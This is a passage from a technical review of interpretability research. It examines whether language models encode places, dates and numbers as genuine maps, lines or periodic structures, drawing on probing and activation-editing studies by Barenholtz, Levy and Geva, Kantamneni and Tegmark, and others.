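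He concludes that accurate decoding, even for new names, can't distinguish a representation of the world from associations between words, though he doesn't claim that models lack such a representation. He argues that most of Llama 2's remaining advantage comes from choosing the right country or century. To show this, he subtracted each country's or century's average from both the predictions and the true values, then correlated what was left. A method that identified only the country or century would score 0. Within countries, Llama 2 scored 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, against 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe, one of the sets of word vectors. Within centuries, no method scored above 0.12 on the names that GloVe covers.

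Barenholtz also replaced each of Llama 2's predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country. This discards all order within countries, yet R² for latitude rose from 0.88 to 0.93. Averaging also cancels random errors, so it would improve the predictions from a genuine but noisy map too. The increase therefore doesn't show that the discarded order was worthless.

### What a blurred timeline would look like

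Low correlations within centuries are weaker evidence for century labels than they seem. The death years in the last table have a standard deviation of 482 years, whereas deaths spread evenly over one century have a standard deviation of only 29. The century therefore accounts for more than 99 per cent of the variance in death years, regardless of the model, and errors of ordinary size can hide the order of people who died in the same century.

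Suppose that the activations contain a true timeline and that the probe reads each year with a random error. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of all the years and $s$ the standard deviation within a century. The overall R² determines the size of the error, and the expected correlation within centuries is

$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + \sigma^2(1-R^2)/R^2}}$$

The table compares this prediction with the correlations that Barenholtz measured.

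| Method | R² for year of death | Correlation expected from a blurred timeline | Measured correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| fastText word vectors, averaged | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Wikipedia2Vec article vectors | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The measured values are close to what a blurred timeline would give and, apart from GloVe's, clearly above the zero that century labels alone would give. Poor ordering within centuries is therefore no reason to doubt that the years are in order overall. The pattern is the same for Llama 2 and the static vectors, so it doesn't favour Llama 2.

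The same calculation gives a different result for places. Countries account for 96 per cent of the variance in latitude and 97 per cent in longitude, so a map blurred only by random error, with Llama 2's R², would give correlations within countries of about 0.48 and 0.42. The measured values were 0.35 and 0.23. For GloVe, the expected values are 0.19 and 0.18, about three times the measured ones. Places therefore cluster by country more than random error would explain, but much less so in Llama 2 than in GloVe. The calculation is rough because it assumes that errors don't depend on a place's location.

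### Removing countries, then continents

Barenholtz next subtracted each country's average activation, which removes everything that a linear function of the country could predict, and trained new probes on the remainder. R² fell to 0.01 or less. However, a perfect map would also have lost nearly all its R² in this test, because the subtraction centres every country on the same point, so a probe can recover only the 4 per cent of the variance in latitude that lies within countries.

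The correlations within countries rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. Llama 2's activations evidently contain more information about location within countries than the original probe used, presumably because separating countries took priority in fitting that probe. When Barenholtz also removed whatever static word vectors could predict beyond the country, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. Averaged word vectors therefore lack most of this information, at least in linear form. For people within centuries, the same step reduced the correlation from 0.13 to 0.03.

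His harshest test left out a whole continent at a time. Every method did worse than always guessing the average position of the places it had to locate. R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude with Llama 2, and −0.03 and −0.68 with the article vectors. With the Americas left out, Llama 2's median error in longitude was about 150 degrees.

A linear probe for longitude would fail this test even if the model represented places on a perfect globe. Suppose the probe is trained on places spread evenly along the equator from 0° to 180° east, with coordinates $(\cos\lambda, \sin\lambda)$. The best linear formula for their longitude is $90 - k\cos\lambda$, for some constant $k$. At 90° west the cosine is zero, so the formula gives 90° east, on the opposite side of the world. The failure on latitude is more informative, because a globe has a straight axis from south to north that a probe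 could have found.

Barenholtz also divided the historical figures into five periods and left out each in turn when training the probes. The transformers did better than the static vectors, with an R² of 0.19 for Llama 2 and 0.11 for Pythia, against negative values for GloVe, Word2Vec and the article vectors. For deaths between 1600 and 1814, Llama 2's median error was 97 years, although its probe was trained on nobody from that period. The average death year in the other periods must be before 1540, so a probe that always guessed that average would typically be wrong by about 170 years or more. GloVe's median error was 183 years. Llama 2's probe can therefore interpolate across a gap of two centuries. It did much worse on the earliest and latest periods, where it had to extrapolate beyond the years in its training data.

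### How fair the comparison is, and how far it reaches

The article vectors have an advantage over a language model such as Llama 2 because the researcher chooses the vector for the intended entity, while Llama 2 has to identify the entity from the tokens of its name. Wikipedia2Vec is also trained on the encyclopedia that supplied the list of places, including its links, which often connect a town to its neighbours and its region. Barenholtz accepts both points and presents the vectors as proof that associations can be sufficient, not as a fair comparison with Llama 2.

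The comparison also depends on the choice of score. Pythia and the article vectors have almost the same R² for places, but Pythia's median error is less than half as large. R² squares the errors, so a few badly misplaced names can outweigh many good predictions. Llama 2's median error is even smaller, about a third of the article vectors'. But knowing every place's country would give a higher R² than Llama 2's, so its smaller median error does not by itself show that it encodes positions within countries.

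Llama 2 7B, released in 2023, was the largest model Barenholtz tested. Behavioural tests of later models suggest that they too locate countries far more reliably than cities. In *GPSBench* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the correct country 96.8 per cent of the time and the correct city 23.0 per cent, while the much smaller Qwen3 8B identified them 59.4 and 1.0 per cent of the time. Country labels would explain this gap, but so would a map accurate only to within a hundred kilometres, because naming a city requires much greater precision than naming a country.

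In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked three recent open models to describe locations within Los Angeles and London, where knowing the country doesn't help tell one place from another. They compared the answers with Airbnb hosts' descriptions. Before extra training, two of the models did worse than a description picked at random from other listings, and the third did only slightly better. The task also tests whether a model can write like an Airbnb host, so the scores may underestimate what the models know.

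Transformers can store precise positions in some settings. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports a linear probe that recovers the latitude and longitude of Manhattan intersections from a trained network with an R² of 0.988. The probe scored about 0.5 on the same network with random weights, so a probe can partly recover location even from an untrained network.

Researchers can also address the worry about labels by giving the probe less freedom. The axis that Feuerstein and colleagues drew between early and late texts has no separate weight for each decade, so it can't memorise a layout. They report that the method also recovers meaningful geographic order.

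Structure that comes from text may also be a real map. Surveyors can reconstruct the layout of a region from enough measurements between pairs of points, and the result is still a map. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) reports that after a language model learned how places lie relative to one another, a nonlinear probe could recover their absolute coordinates from its activations. The researchers divided places between training and testing at random, so the probe could have relied on regional labels, but the experiment does show how a model could form a global arrangement from local statements in text.

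### What turns on the phrase "world model"

Part of the dispute is over what counts as a world model. Gurnee and Tegmark claim only that Llama 2 has "basic ingredients of a world model". Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, propose that a network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear probe, can read a simplified description of the world from its activations. They count the model as learned only if no equally simple function can read the same description from the input data. They say Gurnee and Tegmark's finding may fail this second condition, because co-occurrence statistics already contain a rough linear model of geography.

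Whether it fails depends on what counts as the data. If the data are the tokens of a name, the network adds a great deal. Barenholtz reports an R² of 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude from the average of Llama 2's starting vectors for those tokens, and 0.88 for both from a later layer. If the data are the statistics of the whole training text, the article vectors' score of 0.79 suggests that most of the map was already in the data. People who accept all these numbers can still disagree about whether Llama 2 learned a world model.

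The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *muddles about models*, also accepts the results but argues that correlations are no substitute for a map. He points out that the published map puts dozens of North American cities in the Atlantic. Some of these errors probably come from the probe. A least-squares probe with an R² of 0.91 moves its predictions, on average, 9 per cent of the way towards the mean. If the mean longitude is near zero, New York moves from 74° west to about 67° west, in the ocean.

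Marcus also reports an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, that the map treats longitude as a line with two ends. This results from the target Gurnee and Tegmark chose for the probe, whatever shape the activations have. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) instead trained probes to minimise the distance over the globe's surface between predicted and true locations, and got a map that matched the real one better.

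Davis's stronger objection is that a model may not use the positions a probe finds. He asks whether a model would give distances from the wrong position if the probe put a city in the Atlantic. He expects that it wouldn't, and he and Marcus think a model of the world must be usable for such tasks. Chen and colleagues did find that adjusting activations towards a city's true coordinates helped two small models identify its country. But a country label would be enough for that task, so the experiment doesn't show that the models used positions.

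### A test inside unseen countries

It is still an open question whether activations encode where a place is within its country. Researchers could test this by leaving some countries out of a probe's training data, then scoring only whether the probe orders the places within each of those countries correctly from south to north. A probe that adds up labels would have no weights for the provinces of a missing country, so it should score about zero. A map should give a clearly positive score even if the whole country is in the wrong place. Gurnee and Tegmark, and separately Barenholtz, left out whole regions, but they scored positions on the world map, which mixes errors in placing a whole region with errors in placing locations within it.

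General clues such as snow or palm trees could also produce some order, so researchers would have to run the same test on article vectors and count only the difference between the scores. The test should use a current model and include only places that the model can locate when asked. If the model scored clearly higher than the article vectors, that would mean it has positions that such clues don't supply. If both scored well, the text statistics would already contain a map, and the model might simply have learned it from them.

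Barenholtz suggests separating these possibilities further by using items whose described location or date conflicts with what their names imply. For example, a passage might place an invented village called New Oslo in southern Chile, although "Oslo" is associated with northern Europe. If a probe trained on ordinary places decoded a southern latitude from the activation at a later mention of the village, the model would have taken the village's position from the passage rather than its name.

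## Whether numerals lie on a line, a logarithmic scale or circles

Numbers are the concept we would most expect a language model to represent on a number line, because a numeral specifies its value directly, while a place name only indirectly indicates a latitude. A model still has to learn the order of numbers from text. Llama 3 receives 347 as one token with an arbitrary ID, which doesn't indicate that 347 comes between 346 and 348. Llama 2 and Mistral 7B receive it as three separate digits.

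Researchers have proposed five main encodings. The table shows what each would store for 347, and how far 347 would be from three numbers that differ from it by one in a single digit. The circles have a radius of 1, and the line in the helix is scaled so that a difference of 100 has length 1.

| Encoding | Stored for 347 | Distance to 348 | Distance to 357 | Distance to 447 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
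| Straight line | 347 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Logarithmic line | log₁₀ 347 = 2.54 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.110 |
| One circle per digit | 3, 4 and 7, at 108°, 144° and 252° | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Waves with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 | Angles of 180°, 144°, 252° and 169° | 2.40 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Helix | The same angles and the value 347 | 2.40 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

On either line, 348 is the closest of the three to 347. With digit circles, all three are equally close. With the four waves, 348 is the furthest away, and 447 is in the same place as 347 because they differ by 100, which is a multiple of every period.

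### A straight line with a logarithmic target

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, tested two sizes of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B on questions such as "What is the sum of 347 and 58?", using numbers with 2 to 10 digits. They trained ridge probes on the activation at each number's last digit, and R² was high at every layer. Small neural networks used as probes did no better. Zhu, Dai and Sui took this as evidence that the encoding is linear or nearly so.

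Zhu and colleagues trained the probes to predict a number's base-2 logarithm (8.44 for 347) rather than the number itself, because the range was enormous. Their work shows at most that a weighted sum of coordinates can recover the logarithm, though later papers cite it as evidence for an evenly spaced line.

The probes were also imprecise. At every layer, fewer than half of their predictions fell within 1 per cent of the true number, which for 347 means between 344 and 350. A probe can have a high R² and still make large errors because the numbers vary so much. With numbers of 2 to 10 digits in equal proportions, even an R² of 0.999 would leave a typical error of about 20 per cent.

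To test whether the model uses this encoding, Zhu and colleagues pushed Mistral's activations along the probe's direction in six consecutive layers while the model answered four-digit additions. At best, 73 per cent of the answers increased. Any increase counted as a success, so the test shows that the direction affects the size of the answer, but not how numbers are spaced along it.

The result of another of their experiments fits a number line less well. They had the model add 5678 and 1234, and replaced the activation at the digit 6 with the activation from the same position in 9999. The answer changed from 6912 to 7212, as if the first number had become 5978. A probe on the activation at a given digit can read the value of all the digits up to that point, yet replacing that activation changed only the one digit.

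### Logarithmic compression

On a logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,000, 347 is 85 per cent of the way along, and the gap between 7 and 17 is 31 times as wide as the gap between 347 and 357. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) looked for this compression of larger numbers in six models. They prompted each model to repeat numbers close to powers of ten, then reduced the activations to one dimension.

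They then averaged the positions of the numbers around each power of ten and fitted the gaps between successive averages with

$$\bar{f}(i+1) - \bar{f}(i) \approx \alpha\beta^i$$

where $i$ is the power of ten. On a straight line each gap is ten times the last, so the index $\beta$ is 10. On a logarithmic line all the gaps are equal and $\beta$ is 1. Below 1, the compression is stronger than logarithmic.

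| Model | Spearman correlation with PCA | $\beta$ with PCA | $\beta$ with PLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.93 | 1.33 | 1.93 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 1.15 |

With PCA, which doesn't use the numbers' values, the index is close to 1 or below it in every model. PLS gives a higher index each time because it was fitted to predict the number itself, so it favours directions along which the numbers are more evenly spaced. The same model can therefore appear to have a compressed line or a much more evenly spaced one, depending on the method.

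The experiment includes numbers from 81 to 120 and from 981 to 1,020 but none in between, so it doesn't show where the models place a number like 347. In models that split numbers into digits, larger numbers also have more tokens, so a model that tracked only length would seem to have a logarithmic line. As a control, AlQuabeh and colleagues used random letter strings of matching lengths. One dimension captured less of the variation among the strings than among the numbers, but in Mistral and Pythia the strings still fell roughly in order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.89.

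*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) deals with the length problem better. Under Weber's law, the smallest difference people can notice between two quantities grows in proportion to their size, so 10 and 11 are about as easy to tell apart as 100 and 110. Cacioli put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into ordinary sentences, averaged the activations for each number, and measured the distances between all 325 pairs of averages. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, 25 of the 26 numbers are single tokens, so the number of tokens can't explain their order.

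Differences in logarithms fitted the distances better than plain differences did in all 16 later layers of both Llama and Mistral. Where the logarithmic fit was best in Llama, its R² was 0.83 to 0.88, compared with 0.14 to 0.32 for a straight line. A version of Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern, although the fit was weaker. Nouns as common as the numbers did not show it, so word frequency alone doesn't produce the pattern.

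Cacioli also separated the effect of a number's size from that of its digit count. Log magnitude accounted for 55 to 63 per cent of the variance in the distances and digit count for 8 to 15 per cent. This comparison doesn't test whether the activations record individual digits, such as the final 7 in 347, although it is sometimes read that way. Digit count only distinguishes numbers of different lengths, such as 34 and 347.

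The choice of numbers makes such a record hard to find. Of the 17 numbers from 10 upwards, 16 end in zero, and none has three non-zero digits. Cacioli planned a separate search for periodic patterns if the main fits were very poor. They were not, so Cacioli did not run it.

In the intervention, Cacioli shifted activations along a direction fitted to log magnitude while the models compared quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". At layer 5 of Llama, this changed the probability of an answer 4.1 times as much as shifts in random directions. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was clearest, the ratio was only 1.2. The probe that supplied the direction had 4,096 weights but was fitted to only 26 numbers, so a better direction might have had more effect.

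The compression may reflect how often numbers appear in text. In a sample of 500,000 web documents, Cacioli found that whole numbers become steadily less frequent as they get larger. A system with limited precision does best to space common values farther apart, and for these frequencies the best spacing is roughly logarithmic. Cacioli didn't alter the frequencies to see whether the spacing would change too, so this explanation is still untested.

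### Birth years and populations on the same index

AlQuabeh and colleagues applied their index to properties like those Heinzerling and Inui studied. They asked two Llama models for the birth years of celebrities and the populations of cities and countries, kept the correct answers, and fitted one PLS component to the activation at the question mark. In Llama 3.1 8B, birth years had a Spearman correlation of 0.84 and an index of 0.50, while populations had a correlation of 0.63 and an index of 2.48. In the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, the correlations were 0.03 for birth years and 0.62 for populations.

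They interpret the index of 0.50 for birth years as strong compression, which is doubtful. Birth years have no powers of ten to group by, so they divided the answers into four groups of equal size. If each group held the same number of people, an evenly spaced timeline would also give an index below 1, because most of the celebrities were born recently and so the later groups would be closer together. For populations, which are concentrated at the low end, even spacing would give an index above 1. Even spacing might therefore produce both results.

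For most birth years, a logarithmic scale would differ little from a linear one. The nineteenth century is only about 5 per cent longer than the twentieth on a logarithmic scale. Populations, which run from thousands to billions, would be a much better test, but AlQuabeh and colleagues consider the index unreliable for them because the order is weak.

### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that when Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by exact multiples of 10 or 100. With between four and eight numbers to add, about 80 per cent of the errors affected only one digit of the answer. If the model stored 347 as an approximate position on a line, its mistakes should instead be near misses such as 346 or 349.

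Llama 3 also compared pairs of numbers that differed in one digit. It chose the wrong number 6 per cent of the time when the units digit differed, 3 per cent when the tens digit differed and 8 per cent when the hundreds digit differed. If the numbers lay on a line, 347 and 947 should be much easier to tell apart than 347 and 348.

Levy and Geva therefore trained a separate probe for each digit, like the one Engels and colleagues used for the days of the week but with ten positions on the circle instead of seven. On 200 test numbers held out from those up to 2,000, the probes recovered every digit 91 per cent of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92 per cent in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. The Llama result is more surprising because that model is never given the digits of 347 separately. Accuracy was usually no more than 20 per cent for probes trained on the digits in other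 bases, and less than 1 per cent for a single circular probe trained on the whole number.

Reversing an activation within the plane of one digit's circle should add 5 to that digit, so reversing it for the tens digit of 347 should give 397. Levy and Geva made such edits in layer 3 of Llama while it answered questions of the form "347 + 0 =". The model gave exactly the intended number 10 per cent of the time for the tens digit and 15 per cent for the other two digits. About half of the answers were close to the target. Edits along a straight line, aimed at a specific number, succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. The circles evidently affect the answer, but because most edits to them did not produce the exact number intended, the model may also encode the same number in other ways.

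They suggest that digit circles protect a model from noise. A 1 per cent error on a line turns 347 into 350 or 344, but neighbouring digits on a circle are 36 degrees apart, so a small error leaves every digit readable.

### Sums of waves

A wave with a period of 10 repeats every ten numbers, so it gives 347 the same value as 7, 17 and 357. A wave with a period of 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. Many numbers share the same value on any one wave, but a set of waves with suitable periods identifies a number uniquely. The four waves in the table can't distinguish 347 from 447, so the set also needs a slower wave, such as one with a period of 1,000.

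Researchers look for such waves by listing the starting vectors of the number tokens in numerical order and calculating how strongly their coordinates repeat at each period. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reported strong peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10, and found that the waves are important when a fine-tuned GPT-2 adds.

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, used this pattern to design a probe. For each candidate number from 0 to 999, the probe scores how well a vector matches a learned combination of waves at that number, then picks the number with the highest score. They compared it with probes based on a straight line, a logarithmic line and binary digits, in Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each number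 has only one starting vector, so they tested each probe only on numbers left out of its training.

The wave probe was nearly perfect in every model except OLMo 2 32B, and its accuracy was zero when the vectors were shuffled among the numbers. OLMo 2 32B's vectors show little sign of waves, yet the model got only 0.05 per cent of additions and 0.37 per cent of subtractions wrong. Accurate arithmetic therefore doesn't require waves in the starting vectors, though the model's later layers might create them.

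In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) extended the search to activations in ordinary prose. In six models, wave probes recovered unseen numbers with more than 90 per cent accuracy at most layers. A probe trained on one middle layer usually worked on the others. They left out models with more than 30 billion parameters, so they did not retest OLMo 2 32B.

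### Whether bad encodings cause arithmetic errors

If a model stores a number badly, it should make more mistakes with that number. Kadlčík and colleagues checked how often a wrong answer involved a number that their probe misread. The share ranged from 41 per cent of addition errors in OLMo 2 13B to none of the subtraction errors in Llama 3 8B.

These shares are informative only when compared with how often the misread numbers come up. In Llama 3 1B, the misread numbers were 0, 4, 977 and 999. The addition problems used numbers from 1 to 499, so 4 was the only one that could appear. It appeared in about 0.4 per cent of the problems but was involved in 4.6 per cent of the errors. In subtraction, misread numbers came up in about 0.6 per cent of the problems and 0.4 per cent of the errors. Poor encoding seems to matter for addition in this model, but not for subtraction.

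Kadlčík and colleagues then adjusted the four starting vectors to fit the waves. In problems involving those numbers, the error rate fell from 17.6 to 13.0 per cent for addition and from 8.5 to 7.7 per cent for multiplication.

In a stronger intervention, Štefánik and colleagues took cases where a model had given a wrong answer and moved its activation towards a pattern that their probe would decode as the right one. This corrected up to 30 per cent of multiplication errors and 42 per cent of division errors. Because the method supplies the right answer in the form of waves, the result shows that later layers can use the waves, but it doesn't show that a blurred wave caused the original mistake.

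Probes can also detect errors without correcting them. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave three-digit additions to Gemma 2 2B, which writes its answers one digit at a time. Just before the model wrote an answer, probes predicted with more than 90 per cent accuracy whether the first digit would be right. A circular probe identified the digit the model was about to write with about 92 per cent accuracy, while a straight-line probe failed at every layer.

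### A helix, and how it could add

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combine a line with waves. On a spiral staircase that makes one turn every ten steps, height gives the size of a number and direction gives its last digit, so 357 is directly above 347. Their full version has four periods and writes the activation for a number $a$ as a weighted sum of nine functions:

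$$a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \quad\text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" fitted a helix to the representations of numbers in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. In GPT-J, the main axis of variation jumps at 100, which suggests that the model treats three-digit numbers separately. The fitted helix therefore describes numbers below 100, and applying it to a number like 347 is an extrapolation.

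They gave GPT-J a problem with the wrong first number and replaced the activation at that number with the helix's approximation of the right number's activation. This raised the model's score for the right answer. The table gives the rise at the best layer as a percentage of the rise that the real activation produced. They compared the helix with three other replacements: the real activation's first nine principal components, the circles without the line, and the first nine powers of $a$.

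| Task | Helix | Circles only | Nine components | Powers of $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| $a - 23$ | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| $a / 5$, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| Remainder of $a / 2$ | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

The helix comes close to the real activation for addition and subtraction. It does worse than the principal components on three other tasks, so Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the activations may contain further structure.

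Adding the line to the circles raises the figure for addition only from 82 to 86 per cent. This small gain doesn't show that size hardly matters, because the circles already include information about size. The circle with a period of 100 places the numbers from 0 to 99 in order around a single turn, although it also puts 99 next to 0.

Angles make addition simple. In the sum 347 + 25, the 7 is at 252 degrees on the circle with a period of 10 and the 5 is at 180 degrees. Together they make 432 degrees, which is a full turn and 72 degrees more, the position of 2. The answer, 372, does end in 2, and the full turn has removed the ten that a person would carry. On the circle with a period of 100, the angles for 47 and 25 add up to the angle for 72. A network can add angles without storing them explicitly, because

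$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

and a similar formula gives the sine.

According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, attention heads in GPT-J, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token. Feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for $a + b$, and later blocks convert this into an answer. At some layers, the helix for $a + b$ reproduced the last token's activation better than 27 principal components did, judged by the effect on the answer. The evidence for each step comes mainly from GPT-J, which got 80.5 per cent of the sums right. Other researchers explain arithmetic in language models as a collection of rules of thumb in particular neurons rather than a single algorithm.

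### The same waves without readable remainders

Finding waves in a model's vectors does not show that the model has learned to use them. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, in language models with other designs, and in the static word vectors GloVe and fastText. The peaks also appear in a list of how often each number occurs in the training text, probably because people write round numbers such as 340 and 350 more often than 347.

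They then tested whether a linear probe could identify a number's last digit, which is its remainder when divided by 10. They scored the probe with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance and 100 for perfect accuracy. They trained several networks with about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. A transformer scored 85 and Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design, scored 78. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, stayed at chance, although its peak at 10 was larger than the transformer's.

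A simplified version of their proof shows how this can happen. Suppose that a number's vector has a single coordinate,

$$e(n) = Ar + Bm$$

where $r$ is the last digit and $m$ is the number formed by the other digits. For 347, $r$ is 7 and $m$ is 34. With $A = 1$ and $B = 0.001$, 347 is at 7.034, and all the numbers ending in 7 are close together. With $B = 1$, 347 is at 41, and so is 401. The averages for the ten last digits are equally far apart in both cases, so the peaks linked to a period of 10 are equally strong, but in the second case the groups overlap and a probe can't separate them. Fu and colleagues, who include the team behind the 2024 paper on Fourier features, conclude that a spectrum alone is unreliable evidence of learned structure.

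To find what makes the last digit readable, they trained the same transformer on altered versions of the text.

| Training text | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original | 85 |
| At most eight numbers in a sequence | 77 |
| Split into windows of 64 tokens | 72 |
| At most one number in a sequence | 45 |
| Split into windows of two tokens | 41 |
| Numbers swapped between passages | 29 |
| Every number replaced at random, keeping overall frequencies | Chance |

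The peaks remained after every change, including the last, so the frequencies of the numbers are enough to produce them. Readable digits depend on the words around a number, other numbers nearby and longer context. This supports the explanation from text statistics, but the same text had different effects in different networks. Word2Vec scored only 29, and the LSTM began to learn readable remainders when Fu and colleagues added connections that let information skip layers. The transformer scored 72 with one common training algorithm and 85 with another.

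Training on arithmetic can produce the same structure without any ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch only on addition. When the numbers had up to nine digits, split into tokens of three, probes could read the last digit almost perfectly. To produce each token of the answer, the model had to compute a sum's remainder after division by 1,000. When every number fitted into one token, the model never had to compute a remainder, and the probes stayed near chance.

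The periods also depend on how people write numbers. In transformers trained on addition in base 15, researchers could read off a number's remainder after division by 3, 5 or 15, but not by 2 or 10. The waves in ordinary language models therefore reflect decimal notation and how tokenizers split it, rather than quantity in general. A model may represent a latitude or a birth year recalled from a name without them.

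### One vector can hold several encodings

Most of these findings are compatible. Suppose that a model stores 347 in seven coordinates, with its logarithm in the first and a pair for each digit circle:

$$(2.54,\ -0.31,\ 0.95,\ -0.81,\ 0.59,\ -0.31,\ -0.95)$$

A linear probe for log magnitude would use the first coordinate, and a circular probe for the tens digit would use the fourth and fifth. Each probe would succeed without detecting the other coordinates. If the first coordinate had the most variance, PCA would show a logarithmic line.

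Such a mixture could explain why the digit edits rarely worked exactly. Reversing the tens circle for 347 changes the digits to 397 but leaves the logarithm at 2.54, so later layers receive contradictory information.

*The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) shows directly that one vector can hold both kinds of information. In Qwen2.5-Math, the axis that orders the numbers 1 to 9 by size is at 88.8 degrees to the axis that separates odd from even, so moving along one barely changes the position along the other. The near-right angle isn't surprising, since the odd and the even numbers in this range both average 5. The axis for prime numbers, which tend to be smaller than the composite ones, is at 68.8 degrees to the size axis.

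The encodings conflict if one of them is supposed to explain all the results. A straight or logarithmic line alone can't explain the errors in single digits, and the circles for separate digits don't predict the strong effect of log magnitude on distances. An orderly line isn't always present either, as Bassi and Tomar found no clear curve for magnitude in Gemma 2 or Qwen3.

### Pairs of numbers that would separate the accounts

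A decisive comparison would use all the numbers from 100 to 999, so that every digit varies, and would measure every encoding in the same activations. For example, going from 147 to 247 and going from 847 to 947 both raise the hundreds digit by one and leave the other digits unchanged. The two distances are equal on a straight line and on the digit circles, but on a logarithmic line the first is 4.6 times as long as the second. Comparing 147 with 947 would separate the straight line from the circles, because these numbers are eight steps of a hundred apart on the line but only two steps apart on the hundreds circle, where 9 is next to 0.

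Digit circles and smooth waves are harder to tell apart, because a wave with a period of 100 also gives the tens digit. On a circle for the tens digit, 340 and 349 share one position and 350 is a full step away. On the smooth wave, each increase of 1 moves the angle by 3.6 degrees, so 349 is much closer to 350 than to 340. Levy and Geva's probe predicts only the digit, so it could succeed with either arrangement.

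Researchers could then fit all the encodings together and measure how much each one improves the prediction of activations for unseen numbers. They could also edit the encodings one at a time, and then together, to see which ones the model's answers depend on. If editing the encodings of both size and digits for 347 produced 397 far more often than editing the digits alone, the model would be using both.

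## Whether models use the directions that probes find

Editing a numeral's activation can change a model's arithmetic, and editing Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal representation of the character count changes where it breaks a line. A birth year recalled from a name is a harder case because the year isn't in the prompt.

A probe is trained separately from the model, so it can find a direction that the model's later blocks don't respond to. Suppose a model represents whether a person's name is Latin because this helps it predict words such as "senator" and "legion". A probe could use that representation to estimate the person's birth year, even if the model uses a separate representation of the year when asked for it. The probe would then score well on a direction that doesn't affect the model's answer.

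Activation patching can test whether a model uses the direction that a probe finds. If shifting the model's activations along that direction, towards later years, changes its answer from 1902 to 1929, its later layers must have responded to the shift.

### Moving Karl Popper's birth year

Heinzerling and Inui took the PLS directions from their regressions and used them to edit the activations of 100 new names per property. Each edit shifts an activation $x$ along one component's direction $u_k$:

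$$x' = x + \alpha_s u_k, \qquad s = 1, \dots, 80$$

The 80 values of $\alpha_s$ span the training names' positions along that direction, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Later layers often undo the effect of a single edit, so the researchers edited five consecutive layers, centred 30 per cent of the way through the model. They also edited up to four tokens around the end of the name. They asked the model for a one-word answer, recorded the number, and calculated the Spearman correlation between $\alpha_s$ and the answers for each name.

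These are some of Llama 2 13B's answers for Popper's birth year, with edits along three of the six leading components.

| $\alpha_s$ | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1941 | 1955 | 2012 |
| 0.7 | 1941 | 1955 | 1968 |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 1940 | 1964 |
| 0.4 | 1932 | 1930 | 1957 |
| 0.3 | 1929 | 1930 | 1929 |
| 0.2 | 1902 | 1902 | 1929 |
| 0 (no edit) | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 |
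| −0.1 | 1887 | 1902 | 1882 |
| −0.4 | 1619 | 1902 | 1882 |
| −0.8 | 1888 | 1902 | 1880 |
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1902 | 1880 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

Component 5 works best. Popper's birth year never moves the wrong way, but it moves in jumps, and a full push raises it by 110 years in one direction and lowers it by only 22 in the other. Component 1, which covaries most strongly with birth year, moves the year back to 1619 and then forward to 1888. Component 2 never lowers the year.

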